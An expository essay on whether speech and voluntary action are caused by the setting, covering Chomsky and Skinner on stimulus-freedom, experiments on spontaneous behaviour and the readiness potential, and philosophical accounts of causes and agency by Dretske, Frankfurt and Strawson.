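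Chomsky did not claim in 1959 that speech has no causes. He wrote that anyone would expect to need both information about the stimuli and knowledge of how a complex organism "(or machine)" is built and processes what it takes in to predict what it will do. He disagreed with Skinner about how much the speaker contributes, which Skinner thought was very little.

### Free, unbounded and appropriate

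In *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966), Chomsky called what Descartes had noticed the creative aspect of language use. It has three parts:

- Speech is free of stimulus control. No fixed link ties what a person says to something around him, or to a bodily state such as hunger.
- Speech is unbounded. A speaker can make and understand an unlimited number of sentences, including many that nobody has used before.
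- Speech is appropriate. It usually fits the situation, and other people can follow it.

Language use can be creative in this sense without being artistic. Someone who asks a neighbour to feed the cat is using language creatively, even if he has used the same words before, because he could have gone on to say any number of other things about the cat.

Asoulin (2013), in *The Creative Aspect of Language Use and the Implications for Linguistic Science*, illustrates the unboundedness of language use with a hole in a tree, in a glade, by a stream, in a forest, and so on without limit. He illustrates freedom from stimulus control by pointing out that a person can talk about elephants when there are none nearby, or talk about a book of poems by Lorca while standing among elephants in Africa.

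All three parts have to be present together. A program that strings words together at random is free of its surroundings and can keep producing new strings, but they rarely fit the situation. A recorded voice in a lift says "Doors closing" at the right time, but it can't say anything else. When a person remarks that the lift sounds more cheerful than his boss, the remark fits the situation, but the situation didn't cause it, and he could have said countless other things.

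Appropriateness is the hardest part to define. Asoulin doubts that anyone could list the circumstances a given sentence suits, because people speak in such varied situations and use so many hints and metaphors. Chomsky once relied instead on the listener, who recognises a remark as appropriate and might have said something similar himself. This still doesn't explain what makes the remark appropriate.

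### Inclined but not compelled

Chomsky (2017), in *The Galilean Challenge*, wrote that people's use of language suits their situations but is not caused by them. People are "incited and inclined, but not compelled" to speak as they do. He said that a machine can be impelled to act but not inclined, while people are often inclined but not impelled. He attributed this contrast to Descartes, though Descartes's passage about the talking machine does not mention inclining.

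To incline someone to do something is to make him more likely to do it while leaving him able not to. A baker who puts out free samples, for example, inclines people to buy a cake. The wife's question about the door inclines her husband to say something about it. But if her question makes his reply more likely, it influences him, and most people would call that influence causal. Chomsky's phrase therefore suits the weak claim much better than the strong one.

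A loaded die is inclined to land on six, so inclination does not distinguish minds from dice either. Anyone who wants to say more about the husband has to explain how he can be inclined by what the question means, and not merely pushed in one direction.

Chomsky also quoted a passage from the *Meditations* in which Descartes wrote that when we affirm or deny something, we do not feel that any external force determines us. We feel no such force in most conversations, but people often fail to notice what influences them, so not feeling it is weak evidence that nothing influences them.

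### Three meanings of "stimulus-free"

On the account in McGinn's *Freedom and Bondage in Psychology*, psychologists of the stimulus-response school assumed that a stimulus causes the response, and that one can predict the response from it. A person who calls speech "stimulus-free" might be denying either of these things, or something in between. He might mean that:

1. nobody can predict what a speaker will say from the setting;
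2. the setting does not determine what he says, so that he could say something different in the same setting;
3. nothing in the setting is a cause of what he says.

Saying that an event is unpredictable, that it is undetermined, and that it is uncaused are three different claims. The path of a falling leaf is very hard to predict, but the air and the leaf's shape may determine it completely. Striking a match usually lights it, but not always. The striking therefore doesn't determine that the match will light, but when it does light, the striking is a cause of the flame.

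Chomsky has claimed that speech is unpredictable, undetermined and uncaused. In 1959 he wrote that we cannot predict speech from the stimuli. Asoulin quotes later passages in which Chomsky wrote that speech fits a situation that "evokes it but does not cause it", and that speech is "guided but not determined" by internal states and external conditions. In the same sentence as the second phrase, Chomsky also called speech "uncaused". According to *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, he wrote in 1994 that we have little reason to believe that normal behaviour is caused, at least in any known sense of the word.

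Asoulin suggests a milder interpretation. He says the issue is whether a theory of language gains anything by including the causes of speech, not whether speech has causes. "Stimulus-free" would then be advice to scientists about what to leave out of their theories. But he also says that nothing in the speaker's surroundings could, under any notion of causality, have caused him to talk about Lorca while among the elephants. This goes too far, because something present can cause a person to talk about something absent. If the guide had just asked the speaker what he was reading, the question would be a cause by the but-for test, even with no book of poems in sight.

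### Many causes acting together

In the preface to a 1967 reprint of his review, Chomsky wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer it. The psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale replied in 1970. He argued that Skinner had put forward the hypothesis that the principles found in the laboratory would also account for speech. On this hypothesis, many variables act jointly to produce each remark, so nobody should expect to predict the remark from the painting alone. One would also need to know, for example, who was listening and what the speaker had learned to say in such company.

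An observer can identify some of these variables before anyone speaks. Suppose an art teacher shows the painting to her students in an examination, and a couple later look at it with a decorator in their living room. Anyone could predict that the teacher will hear "Dutch" more often and that the decorator will hear more about the wallpaper. This answers part of Chomsky's objection, because the prediction doesn't require inventing a new property of the painting after each remark.

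However, we make the prediction by considering that the students know something about Dutch painting and want to pass. Their history of reinforcement is as hard to find out as that of Skinner's dinner guest. If a follower of Skinner adds a new variable whenever a prediction fails, the hypothesis has the same fault as explaining each remark by another of the painting's endless properties. MacCorquodale is right that Chomsky did not disprove the hypothesis, but MacCorquodale gave little reason to believe it.

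If many variables produce each remark, the painting is still one of its causes. MacCorquodale could therefore accept that the setting alone does not determine what a viewer says, but he would disagree with Chomsky about what else helps determine it.

### Rey on hidden causes

The philosopher Georges Rey admires most of Chomsky's work. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes the first two parts of Rey's 2020 book, *Representation of Language*, as largely supportive of Chomsky. But he does not think people escape causation when they speak. *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* quotes his view that behaviour is "every bit as 'compelled'" as the motions of a machine.

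Rey's reason for thinking a machine could do so much comes from computers. In Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview With Georges Rey*, he says that mental processes are computations on representations, which are inner states that stand for things such as words or edges. He thinks this offers an answer to Descartes's problem of how a material thing can think. A speaker whose mind worked this way could talk about elephants without seeing any, because his memory would contain a representation of them. Two such speakers could look at the same painting and say different things because they remembered different things, or because one was hungry. An observer who couldn't see these inner states would find their speech as unpredictable as he finds people's speech now.

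*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* replies that Rey's side assumes what it has to prove, which is that inner and outer causes are enough to explain what people say. It also argues that adding more inner causes does not explain why speech fits the situation. Leaves blown about by the wind follow complicated paths, but they don't land in a pattern that answers a question.

The first reply is fair up to a point, since nobody has traced all the causes of even one ordinary remark. But for the same reason, Chomsky's defenders cannot show that the causes are absent. We would expect speech to be unpredictable whether or not its inner causes are complete, so its unpredictability gives neither side much support.

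The second reply shows that complexity is not enough, and Rey could agree. How the causes are organised also matters. A calculator's answer fits the sum because of how the keys affect the parts inside it, and the leaves have no such organisation. The example is limited, since a calculator does only what its user asks, but it shows that a caused response can also be the right one. A defender of Chomsky needs some further reason to treat a remark's fit with the situation as evidence that the situation didn't cause it.

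### Replying to a remark that made no difference

Descartes's test also raises a more direct difficulty for the claim that the setting is not a cause at all. To pass, a machine must reply to what someone says to it, saying one thing when he asks about the weather and another when he asks about his hat. The reply must therefore depend on the question. Cordemoy's "great sequel" requires the same dependence throughout a conversation.

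A remark can fit a question by luck, as the husband's words to his brother on the phone fitted his wife's question. But if his remarks fit what she says all evening and he hears none of it, she will look for another explanation. Leibniz could explain the fit by a prearranged harmony, but Chomsky does not appeal to anything like that. Chomsky's argument requires that the wife's words affect what her husband says. If a passing lorry drowned them out, the change in his replies would show that they do.

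A defender could say that her words make a difference as a reason, and that reasons are not causes. That is a serious position, but the husband still has to hear and understand the question before it can be a reason for him. Another defence, which Carchidi takes from the philosopher James McGilvray, is that tracing a remark to something in the speaker's surroundings only interprets it as part of a pattern, and does not establish the well-defined causality of a serious theory. On that view, "uncaused" means that no scientific law connects the setting with the remark. This may well be true, but many events with ordinary causes would then count as uncaused too, such as a fall caused by slipping on a banana skin, since no science has a law about banana skins.

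So the claim that nothing in the setting causes speech is false, unless "cause" is used much more narrowly than usual. The claim that nobody can predict speech from the setting is mostly true, though the wife can predict that her husband will mention the door. The most useful claim is the intermediate one, that the setting alone does not determine what people say. Different viewers say different things about the same painting, and the same viewer says different things on different days.

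The weak claim is that the setting does not determine what a speaker says, and the same is true of how Dewey's child responds to the candle. Chomsky's further claim, that inner states do not determine speech either, is much more ambitious. Nobody can test it, and the same is true of Reid's claim about the power to do otherwise. Speech is distinctive because of how many remarks are open to a speaker and how regularly he finds one that fits.

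### What Chomsky thinks science can explain

Chomsky separates the question of how a finite brain can produce an unlimited number of sentences from the question of why a person says a particular thing on a particular day. Nobody could answer the first question clearly until the twentieth century, when Alan Turing and other mathematicians showed how a finite set of rules can keep producing new results. Linguists could then use this work to study what a person knows when he knows a language, without trying to answer the second question. Similarly, a psychologist can study what someone knows about multiplication separately from the mistakes he makes when he multiplies large numbers in his head.

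In one of Chomsky's examples, "Birds that fly instinctively swim" can mean either that the birds fly by instinct or that they swim by instinct. "Instinctively, birds that fly swim" can only mean that they swim by instinct, even though "fly" is closer to "instinctively" than "swim" is. Chomsky concludes that the rules of language depend on how words are grouped into phrases rather than how far apart they are. He thinks this knowledge is inborn. Other linguists disagree, but both sides can test what children understand.

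He does not expect similar progress on why someone uses the sentence when they do, and says this free use "remains a mystery". McGilvray (2005), in *Meaning and creativity*, also sees little reason to think there can be a science of free action, and notes that people use words for all sorts of purposes. Carchidi explains this pessimism by saying that speech seems neither determined nor random, and that people may be unable to understand anything that is neither.

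If the setting is one of several causes of speech, it can influence what a person says without determining it. That removes some of the mystery, but it does not explain how a person finds an apt remark among endless possible ones, usually within a second. Perhaps nobody will ever explain this, but the failure of Skinner's theory is poor evidence that nobody will, since he left out most of what goes on inside the speaker.

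The difficulty extends beyond language. Chomsky quotes the neuroscientists Emilio Bizzi and Robert Ajemian on how someone raises an arm. They said we have some idea of how the puppet and its strings work, but "we lack insight into the mind of the puppeteer". Chomsky agrees that even the simplest voluntary movement raises the same question. If so, one could look for an answer in creatures that cannot speak, and in movements much simpler than a conversation.

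## Experiments on activity that no present stimulus explains

Early in the twentieth century, many physiologists thought walking was made up of reflexes. Charles Sherrington, whose work dominated the study of movement, held that each movement of a leg stimulates sensors in the muscles, and that their signals set off the next movement. If he was right, an animal that received no signals from its legs could not keep stepping.

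### Stepping without feeling the legs

Thomas Graham Brown tested this on cats in Sherrington's own laboratory in Liverpool and published the result in 1911. He cut the nerve roots that carry sensation from the hind legs into the spinal cord, and paralysed all the muscles of those legs except one pair, which moved an ankle. Then he cut through the spinal cord, some distance from the part that controls the legs. The ankle began to bend and straighten alternately, almost exactly as it did in cats that still had sensation in those muscles. Calabrese and Marder (2026), in *Blue plaque review series*, quote his conclusion that the rhythm comes from changes within the spinal cord, and that sensation mainly adjusts each movement to the surroundings.

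The stepping is strong evidence against the theory that each step is a response to the one before. But Graham Brown did set it off, by cutting the spinal cord. The biologist T. H. Huxley had earlier compared such cases to an instrument on which a single key starts a musical box. The movement began when it did because of the cut, and took the form of stepping because of how the spinal cord is organised.

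Other physiologists largely ignored Graham Brown for fifty years. In 1961 Donald Wilson, who had hoped to show that sensors in a locust's wings generate the rhythm of its flight, removed all sensation from the wings and blew air at the head. The locust still beat its wings in a coordinated rhythm, though more slowly than usual. Wilson and a colleague, Wyman, then took locusts without heads and replaced the wind with random electrical stimulation of the nerve cord. The rhythm still appeared, and it can't have come from random stimulation. Ikeda and Wiersma isolated the nerve cord of a crayfish, and without any stimulation it produced the rhythm that drives the small paddles under the animal's tail.

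Sherrington may still have been partly right. *Operation regimes of spinal circuits controlling locomotion and role of supraspinal drives* reports simulations of a cat's spinal cord. They suggest that an intact cat needs signals from its legs to walk slowly, but can generate the basic rhythm without them at 0.4 metres per second or more. A simulated cat with a cut cord needs these signals at every speed. Graham Brown's cats stepped without them, perhaps because the fresh cut was still stimulating the cord.

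### Turning in a white drum

Stepping is regular, so it is easy to predict once it has started. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) studied the less regular sudden turns that fruit flies make in flight. They glued each fly to a small copper hook and let it beat its wings for thirty minutes in the middle of a drum about six centimetres across. An instrument measured how hard the fly tried to turn. Thirteen of the flies kept trying to turn even though their drum was white, evenly lit and motionless, so that nothing they did changed what they saw.

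The turns might have been random noise in the fly's brain. If a turn had been equally likely at every moment, long gaps between turns would have been rare, but there were too many of them. The chance of a turn might instead have drifted up and down at random, which can produce long gaps. To test this, the researchers shuffled the gaps, changing their order but not their lengths. The shuffled records lacked a kind of structure that the originals had, so the length of a gap depended partly on the gaps before it.

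The researchers also used part of each record to forecast the rest. Nonlinear models, in which effects need not be proportional to their causes, forecast the turns better than linear ones. Maye and colleagues concluded that a largely deterministic process inside the fly starts the turns, but that this process is too unstable for anyone to predict the turns exactly. If so, inner causes can make behaviour unpredictable from the setting, as Rey thinks they do in human speech.

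The experiment makes it very unlikely that changes in what the fly saw caused its turns. It doesn't rule out every stimulus, since the fly still had light in its eyes and a hook glued to its body, and the researchers assumed it was trying to escape. However, a constant stimulus could explain only why the fly kept turning, not why it turned at one moment rather than another.

Flies rely much more on vision when there is something to see. In *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila*, Censi, Straw and colleagues (2013) found that a single feature of what a freely flying fly saw was enough to explain 93 per cent of its decisions to turn. The two results are compatible, just as a driver on a winding road turns the wheel mostly because of the bends but might still turn it in an empty car park.

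Maye and colleagues went further and concluded that "genuine spontaneity", which they linked to voluntariness, is a biological trait even in flies. That doesn't follow from instability, because the weather is also unstable and a storm does nothing voluntarily. Their suggestion that unpredictable turns are useful, for example to a female house fly being chased by a male, is more plausible. The turns may serve a purpose, but the fly need not have that purpose in mind or control when it turns.

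### A brain at rest

The human brain is also active when a person is doing nothing in particular. Raichle (2015) notes in *The restless brain* that the brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of its energy. When someone starts a task, the brain's energy use often rises by less than 5 per cent, and some areas become less active. An analysis of nine brain-imaging studies, with 134 people in total, found a network of these areas, which researchers now call the default mode network.

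These figures show that the brain is never idle, but not that stimuli matter little to what it does. Some of the energy goes on upkeep, since nerve cells constantly replace their proteins. A small share of the energy can also make a large difference, just as the driver of a lorry uses far less energy than its engine but determines where it goes.

The form of the activity is better evidence. In the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats, researchers recorded patterns that arose without a stimulus and closely resembled those produced by showing the cats vertical stripes. This ongoing activity was as strong as the response to a stimulus, and it helped explain why the same stimulus had different effects at different times. If the same is true of people, a husband's reply to his wife's question could depend on what his brain was already doing when she asked it.

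The simplest stimulus-response model, in which nothing happens in a creature until a stimulus arrives, is therefore false. Skinner could have accepted this, since he never claimed that stimuli elicit everything an animal does.

Not all of this activity should be treated as thinking, though. Raichle points out that the coordinated patterns found in resting brains continue under anaesthesia and during sleep, so they are probably not mainly the result of daydreaming. To find out how often people's thoughts wander from what is in front of them, researchers have to ask them.

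### Thoughts with no obvious cue

In *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind*, Killingsworth and Gilbert (2010) used an iPhone application to question 2,250 adults at random moments of the day. Each adult answered about eight times on average. When asked "Are you thinking about something other than what you're currently doing?", they said yes 46.9 per cent of the time, and at least 30 per cent of the time during every activity except making love.

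Killingsworth and Gilbert called this "stimulus-independent thought", but they didn't ask what had set the thoughts off. If the application had contacted the husband at the wheel just after his wife asked about the door, he could truthfully have reported thinking about something other than driving, and his thought would have counted as mind wandering even though her question had prompted it. Killingsworth and Gilbert did find that a person's activity had little effect on whether their mind wandered, but their list of 22 activities, which included working and praying, left out most of what might prompt a thought, such as a song on the radio.

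Involuntary memories come to mind without any attempt to recall them. *Metamemory for involuntary autobiographical memories and semantic mind‐pops* reports that Dorthe Berntsen and others have consistently found that cues people happen to encounter play an important part. A nine-year-old in that study said that a cloud shaped like a teddy had brought back a memory of getting one. An adult smelled something like her grandmother's flat and remembered getting lost in the building as a child. In *Involuntary Autobiographical Memories in Schizophrenia*, patients and healthy people each reported fifteen such memories and what had triggered them. They could answer "none", but they often named a place or a person.

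One weakness of this evidence is that someone who suddenly remembers her grandmother's flat may look around for a reason and settle on a nearby smell. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting the cues themselves.

In *A closer look at the timecourse of mind wandering*, people watched a screen for 1,020 two-second trials and pressed a key on the 30 trials when the lines on it were vertical. On 192 trials the screen also showed a phrase unrelated to the task, such as "long hair" or "jet lag", which works out to about one phrase every eleven seconds for 34 minutes. *Tracking the Dynamics of Mind Wandering* used 210 phrases in a similar task, with equal numbers of pleasant, unpleasant and neutral ones. In *Convergent validation of the Involuntary Autobiographical Memory Inventory across levels of analysis*, published in 2026, people were interrupted 23 times during such a task and asked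 what they were thinking.

According to *Recovered memories of trauma as a special (or not so special) form*, such tasks rest on the observation that the cues for involuntary memories are usually easy to identify and are mostly words that people hear or read. In the schizophrenia study, places and people were more common triggers than words, perhaps because people encounter more places and faces in daily life than at a screen.

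However, people in these experiments report few memories. In *The Effects of Instruction on the Frequency and Characteristics*, those who reported only memories averaged 7.55 each, while those who reported every thought averaged 4.48 memories. The corresponding averages in an earlier study by Manila Vannucci and colleagues were 9.25 and 6.92. If such tasks use anywhere near two hundred phrases, most of the phrases bring back no memory. *Why are we not flooded by involuntary thoughts* addresses this puzzle by testing whether people hold such thoughts back.

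We can't tell from these averages alone how many of the memories would have come without any phrases. To find out, researchers need to compare people who see different numbers of phrases. *Dataset of autobiographical and future-related thoughts recorded during a laboratory vigilance task* (Barzykowski, Ilczuk and Kvavilashvili, 2024) contains data from two studies of 240 people each that varied how the phrases appeared and how much people had to keep in mind.

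So a thought that seems to come from nowhere often has an outer cue, and Killingsworth and Gilbert's 46.9 per cent must include many such thoughts. But a cue is rarely enough by itself, as the weak claim would lead us to expect. "Long hair" may remind one person of an old girlfriend and another of nothing at all, and the phrase cannot explain the difference.

### When drifting activity crosses a threshold

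Neuroscientists have tried to detect the start of a movement that has no cue. In a typical experiment, a person with electrodes on her scalp presses a button whenever she likes. The electrodes record a slow change in voltage, the readiness potential, which begins about two seconds before she moves. Many researchers thought it began when her brain started to prepare the movement, or even when her brain unconsciously decided to move.

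In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed another explanation, in which brain activity fluctuates constantly and the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. In their model, activity *x* changes in each short interval Δ*t* by (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* plus a random amount. *I* is a constant push, which reflects the person's knowledge that she is supposed to press the button at some point, and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. Without the random part, *x* would settle at *I*/*k*. If the threshold is slightly higher than that, the push keeps activity close to the threshold, and a chance fluctuation eventually carries it across.

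The readiness potential then results partly from how researchers calculate it. A single recording is too noisy to read, so they line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. If someone averaged a river's level before each of its floods in the same way, the result would rise smoothly, even if the river had fluctuated for weeks and nothing special had happened when the average began to rise.

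Schurger and colleagues tested a prediction of the model, which *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes. They sometimes played a sound, at an unpredictable moment, as a signal to press the button at once. If people's brain activity was already near the threshold when the sound came, they should have responded faster. As predicted, the fast responses followed a slow change in voltage that had begun well before the sound. The sound caused people to press, but how quickly they pressed depended on their earlier brain activity.

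Later work has refined this account without settling it. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, replaced the model's noise with more realistic noise, in which each fluctuation is related to earlier ones. Alexander and colleagues found that the readiness potential was about as large before decisions that involved no movement as before decisions to move, so it can't simply be preparation to move. *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation* reports a build-up of neural activity several seconds before people moved, in both sensory and motor areas of the brain.

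In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) had people wait for something to appear on a screen. In some trials people could skip the wait when they chose, which gave them a reason to act, and in others the experimenters told them when to skip. Recordings of brain activity from different trials became more alike before the skips that people chose for themselves. People may prepare for a chosen act in a regular way, although random drifts in brain activity that all end at the same threshold would also become more alike as they approached it.

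*Probing for intentions*, a 2025 study, concludes that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. This fits both the threshold model, in which there would be nothing to be aware of until the threshold was close, and the older view that preparation begins unconsciously. The study's introduction describes the signal's meaning as still contested.

If the model is right, it explains less about choice than it may seem to, because everyone in the experiment had already agreed to press the button and had no reason to press it at one moment rather than another. A chance fluctuation could therefore determine when they pressed it without determining whether they did. The fluctuation would then be an occasion in Descartes's sense, though for a movement rather than an idea.

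A movement isn't an act just because it starts inside the body. A hiccup starts there too, and nobody thinks of it as something a person does. The woman with the button, unlike someone with hiccups, knows what she is doing and can usually stop her finger if she changes her mind. She would have this guidance over her movement even if a sound had prompted her to press.

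## Later theories of triggers, causes and an agent's control

The woman with the button had a reason to press it, because she had agreed to take part in the experiment. But a physiologist who traced every signal from her brain to her finger might explain the movement without mentioning her agreement. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the American philosopher Fred Dretske argued that such reasons still explain something, because what people believe and want determines what they do, even though nerves move their muscles. His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause.

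### Why the mouse moves the cursor

Dretske illustrated the distinction with a computer in a later article, *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*. When someone moves the mouse, the cursor moves. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause, which the effect regularly follows. But it moves the cursor only because of the computer's hardware and programming. Dretske called these structuring causes, because they cause the trigger to produce its effect. If the cursor goes left whenever a user moves the mouse to the right, telling her that she moved the mouse won't help, because she needs to know about the settings.

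Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the example of a thermostat that turns on the heater in his house when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause. It turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because someone connected the thermostat to the heater. That person's work was a triggering cause of the connection, so the same event can be a triggering cause of one thing and a structuring cause of another.

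Dretske applied this to people by explaining why a man raises his arm, rather than why the arm rises. The arm can rise without the man raising it, for example if a nurse lifts it. Dretske took raising an arm to be a process in which something inside the man causes the arm to rise. Nerve signals trigger the movement, and the man's reasons explain why those signals lead to that movement.

To show how a reason could do this, Dretske described how an inner state becomes a belief. Suppose that a state occurs in a cat's brain only when someone opens the food cupboard. The state then indicates that the cupboard is open. If the cat runs to the kitchen at such times, it finds food, and its brain gradually links the state to running. On Dretske's account, the state now has the function of indicating an open cupboard, because the link formed because of what the state indicated. The state can also now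 occur by mistake, for example if a new door creaks like the cupboard. Dretske held that such a state is a belief, and that the cat's desire for food is its tendency to build links that bring it food. The belief and the desire explain why the state makes the cat run to the kitchen rather than hide under the bed.

This resembles Skinner's account of the pigeon, but Dretske counted the lasting change in the animal as part of its mind. If Dretske was right, the wife's question about the door was the triggering cause of her husband's reply, and his beliefs and desires were structuring causes.

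### Ludwig's objections

Ludwig's deepest objection is that the state gets its function only once it makes the cat run, so having that function can't be why it came to make the cat run. Similarly, a firm might hire a woman as its interpreter because she speaks Portuguese, but not because she was already its interpreter. Only the fact that the state used to occur when the cupboard was open explains the cat's running.

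Dretske answered this in 1991, when Ludwig presented an earlier version of his paper. He said that the belief still helps to explain the behaviour, because it points to the earlier facts that caused that behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of how people talk. If someone says that a firm sent a woman to Lisbon because she is its interpreter, we can guess which of her abilities the firm needed. But Ludwig seems right to reply that pointing to a cause is not the same as being one, and that Dretske had set out to show that reasons themselves make a causal difference.

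Ludwig also objects that one belief can lead to many different acts. A timid man who believes that someone has insulted him may do nothing, while a hot-tempered one may hit back or plan the other man's downfall. The same man may react differently next week. A link from one inner state to one movement can't explain this, for much the same reason that Pavlov's method couldn't explain a new joke. Explanations by reasons also don't seem to depend on past training. Ludwig argues that even if someone had come into existence five minutes ago, we could explain what he did by what he believed and wanted.

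Ludwig thinks people have exaggerated the threat from physiology. His desk's solidity explains why his computer doesn't sink through it. A physicist could instead cite the forces between the two surfaces. These explanations don't compete, since the desk's microscopic structure accounts for both the solidity and the forces. He suggests that reasons depend on the brain in a similar way, though he admits that philosophers still have to work out how.

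These objections don't defeat the distinction between triggering and structuring causes, because it doesn't depend on Dretske's theory of belief. The distinction applies to thermostats too, so it can't show that anything has a mind. The word "trigger" can mislead because it suggests an event that affects only when something happens. A trigger can also affect what happens, as when moving a computer mouse determines where the cursor goes.

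### Eight songs and a coin

Philosophers of science call a cause more specific the more finely it determines its effect. *Causation in Biology* (Woodward 2009) connects specificity with what David Lewis called influence, which is roughly how far different changes in the cause lead to different changes in the effect. In the ideal case, each state of the cause has a different effect.

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a way to measure this with information theory. The measure is the mutual information between a cause X and its effect Y:

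I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y), the entropy of the effect, is how uncertain the effect is before anyone knows the state of the cause. Its value in bits is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all possible outcomes, where *p* is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among eight equally likely outcomes has three. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains once someone knows the state of the cause. H(Y) minus H(Y|X) is the part of the variation in the effect that the cause accounts for.

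Shared information measures causation only if someone sets the cause independently. If a jukebox lights up the title of each song it plays, the lit title always matches the song, so the two share a great deal of information. But switching on a different light by hand would not change the music, so the title has no effect on the song.

Suppose the jukebox has eight buttons, each playing a different song, and an experimenter presses them equally often. The song then has an entropy of 3 bits. Once we know which button she pressed, we know the song, so H(Y|X) is zero and the button accounts for all 3 bits.

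Now suppose that another player has no buttons. If someone inserts a coin, it plays one of eight songs at random, and otherwise it stays silent. The experimenter inserts a coin half the time. Silence then has a probability of 1/2, and each song has a probability of 1/16:

H(Y) = (1/2 × 1) + 8 × (1/16 × 4) = 2.5 bits

Without a coin, silence is certain. With a coin, eight songs are equally likely, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. Knowing whether a coin was inserted therefore leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so the coin accounts for 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 bit.

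This one bit concerns only whether there is music, since the coin doesn't make any song more likely than another. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) discusses similar cases in biology, where one protein can trigger the formation of an entire body part. Biologists say such a protein merely "permits" the process, and contrast it with causes that instruct. If Descartes's occasions affected only when the mind formed an idea, and not which idea it formed, they were permissive causes, but still causes, as the coin is. We can therefore keep the contrast Descartes had in mind without accepting either the strong claim or Hume's choice between constant conjunction and no relation at all.

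Griffiths and colleagues also show that specificity is not well defined until each state of the cause has a probability. If the experimenter presses only two of the eight buttons, equally often, the buttons account for 1 bit instead of 3, though nothing inside the jukebox has changed. Similarly, if the wife can only ask about the door or say nothing, her choice can account for at most 1 bit of the variation in what her husband says.

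### Seventeen times twenty-four

Low specificity doesn't show that a mind is at work. The coin leaves 1.5 bits of the choice of song unexplained, but those bits come from a device that picks songs at random and isn't an agent.

High specificity doesn't exclude thought either. The question "What is 17 times 24?" fixes the answer, 408, for anyone who calculates well, yet most people have to think about it. A pupil might multiply 17 by 20 to get 340, multiply 17 by 4 to get 68, and add the two. If her teacher picks at random from eight such problems with different answers, the question accounts for all 3 bits of the variation in what she says. If she guessed, the question would account for less of the variation, though she would be thinking less.

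Since the pupil and the jukebox both score 3 bits, we can't use this measure to tell which of them thinks. We have to look at what happens between the question and the answer. If the pupil gets 407, she may notice that the answer must end in 8, because 7 times 4 is 28, and go back over her work. A jukebox with a record in the wrong slot doesn't check for the error and plays the wrong song to the end.

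### The driver who does nothing

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt used this kind of control to distinguish actions from other movements. According to *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, he held that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the agent is in control of it, not on what caused it. Many earlier philosophers had held that an action is a movement with the right mental causes. Frankfurt gave the example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. Gravity moves the car, and the driver may be satisfied with its speed and direction and do nothing. He is still guiding the car if he is ready to steer or brake when he needs to.

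A movement can also have a fitting mental cause without being an action. Peacocke, in *Mental Action*, discusses Donald Davidson's example of a climber who intends to drop his partner. The intention makes him so nervous that his hands slip on the rope and his partner falls. The climber intended the fall, and his intention caused it, but he did not drop his partner intentionally. Frankfurt could explain this by saying that the climber had lost control of his hands. Defenders of causal theories answer that the intention has to cause the movement in the right way, but Peacocke thinks it is unclear how they can specify that way.

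Guidance doesn't require much of a mind. Frankfurt thought that a spider guides its legs when it walks, though not when a boy ties strings to them and pulls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the spider's walking as purposeful activity, which it distinguishes from intentional action and from the autonomous acts of self-conscious people. Our pupils also adjust, widening as the light fades and narrowing when it returns, but Frankfurt held that a mechanism in the body guides them and the person does not. That is surely right, but it doesn't explain what makes guidance the person's own.

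One useful sign is what Elizabeth Anscombe called knowledge without observation. People usually know what they are doing without watching themselves. The driver knows that he is letting the car roll, but he would need a mirror to see what his pupils are doing. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) argues that recent theories based on guidance, which were meant to cover habitual and automatic actions, are problematic, and then also turns to Anscombe.

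Frankfurt was concerned with bodily movements, and Peacocke remarks that he "defined mental action out of existence". But her examples show how to extend the idea to thought. Someone silently reciting the American pledge of allegiance can notice a wrong word and go back. She has in mind what she is trying to recite and uses it to correct herself, as a person tracing a picture brings the pen back to the line. The pupil did much the same when she checked the last digit of her answer.

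### Waiting for thoughts to come

Galen Strawson argued in 2003 that people do much less of their thinking than this suggests. A person can set her mind to a problem, concentrate or clear her head, but after that, he wrote, she is "waiting for content to come to mind". Seli (2017) quotes one of his examples in *Strawson’s Case for Mental Passivity*. Strawson announces that he is going to think something, though he doesn't yet know what. The thought that swifts live their lives on the wing then comes to him without his having decided to think it.

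In a passage quoted in Wu's *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, Strawson called reasoning towards a decision a "distinctively rational reflex", which some people experience as action. But he wrote that our thoughts are still our own, even though consciousness does not directly produce them.

A defender of Strawson could point out that nobody can choose a particular thought in advance. To choose the thought that the answer is 408, the pupil would already have to be thinking of 408. Seli replies that someone who knew the outcome exactly would not need to work it out. A pupil who settled on 408 before she began would not be calculating. Her control consists in making her answer depend on the numbers.

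Strawson also wrote that a person can make a thought occur "only by doing something else". Seli considers this too strict a test for action, and argues that even the mental efforts Strawson counts as actions would fail it. Turning on a light is something people do, even though they do it by pressing a switch. In Seli's own example, someone divides 1216 by 8. He makes an effort, and the thought that he should divide 12 by 8 comes to him. With a little more effort he gets 1 with a remainder of 4. Each result comes to him, but he keeps the process going until he reaches 152.

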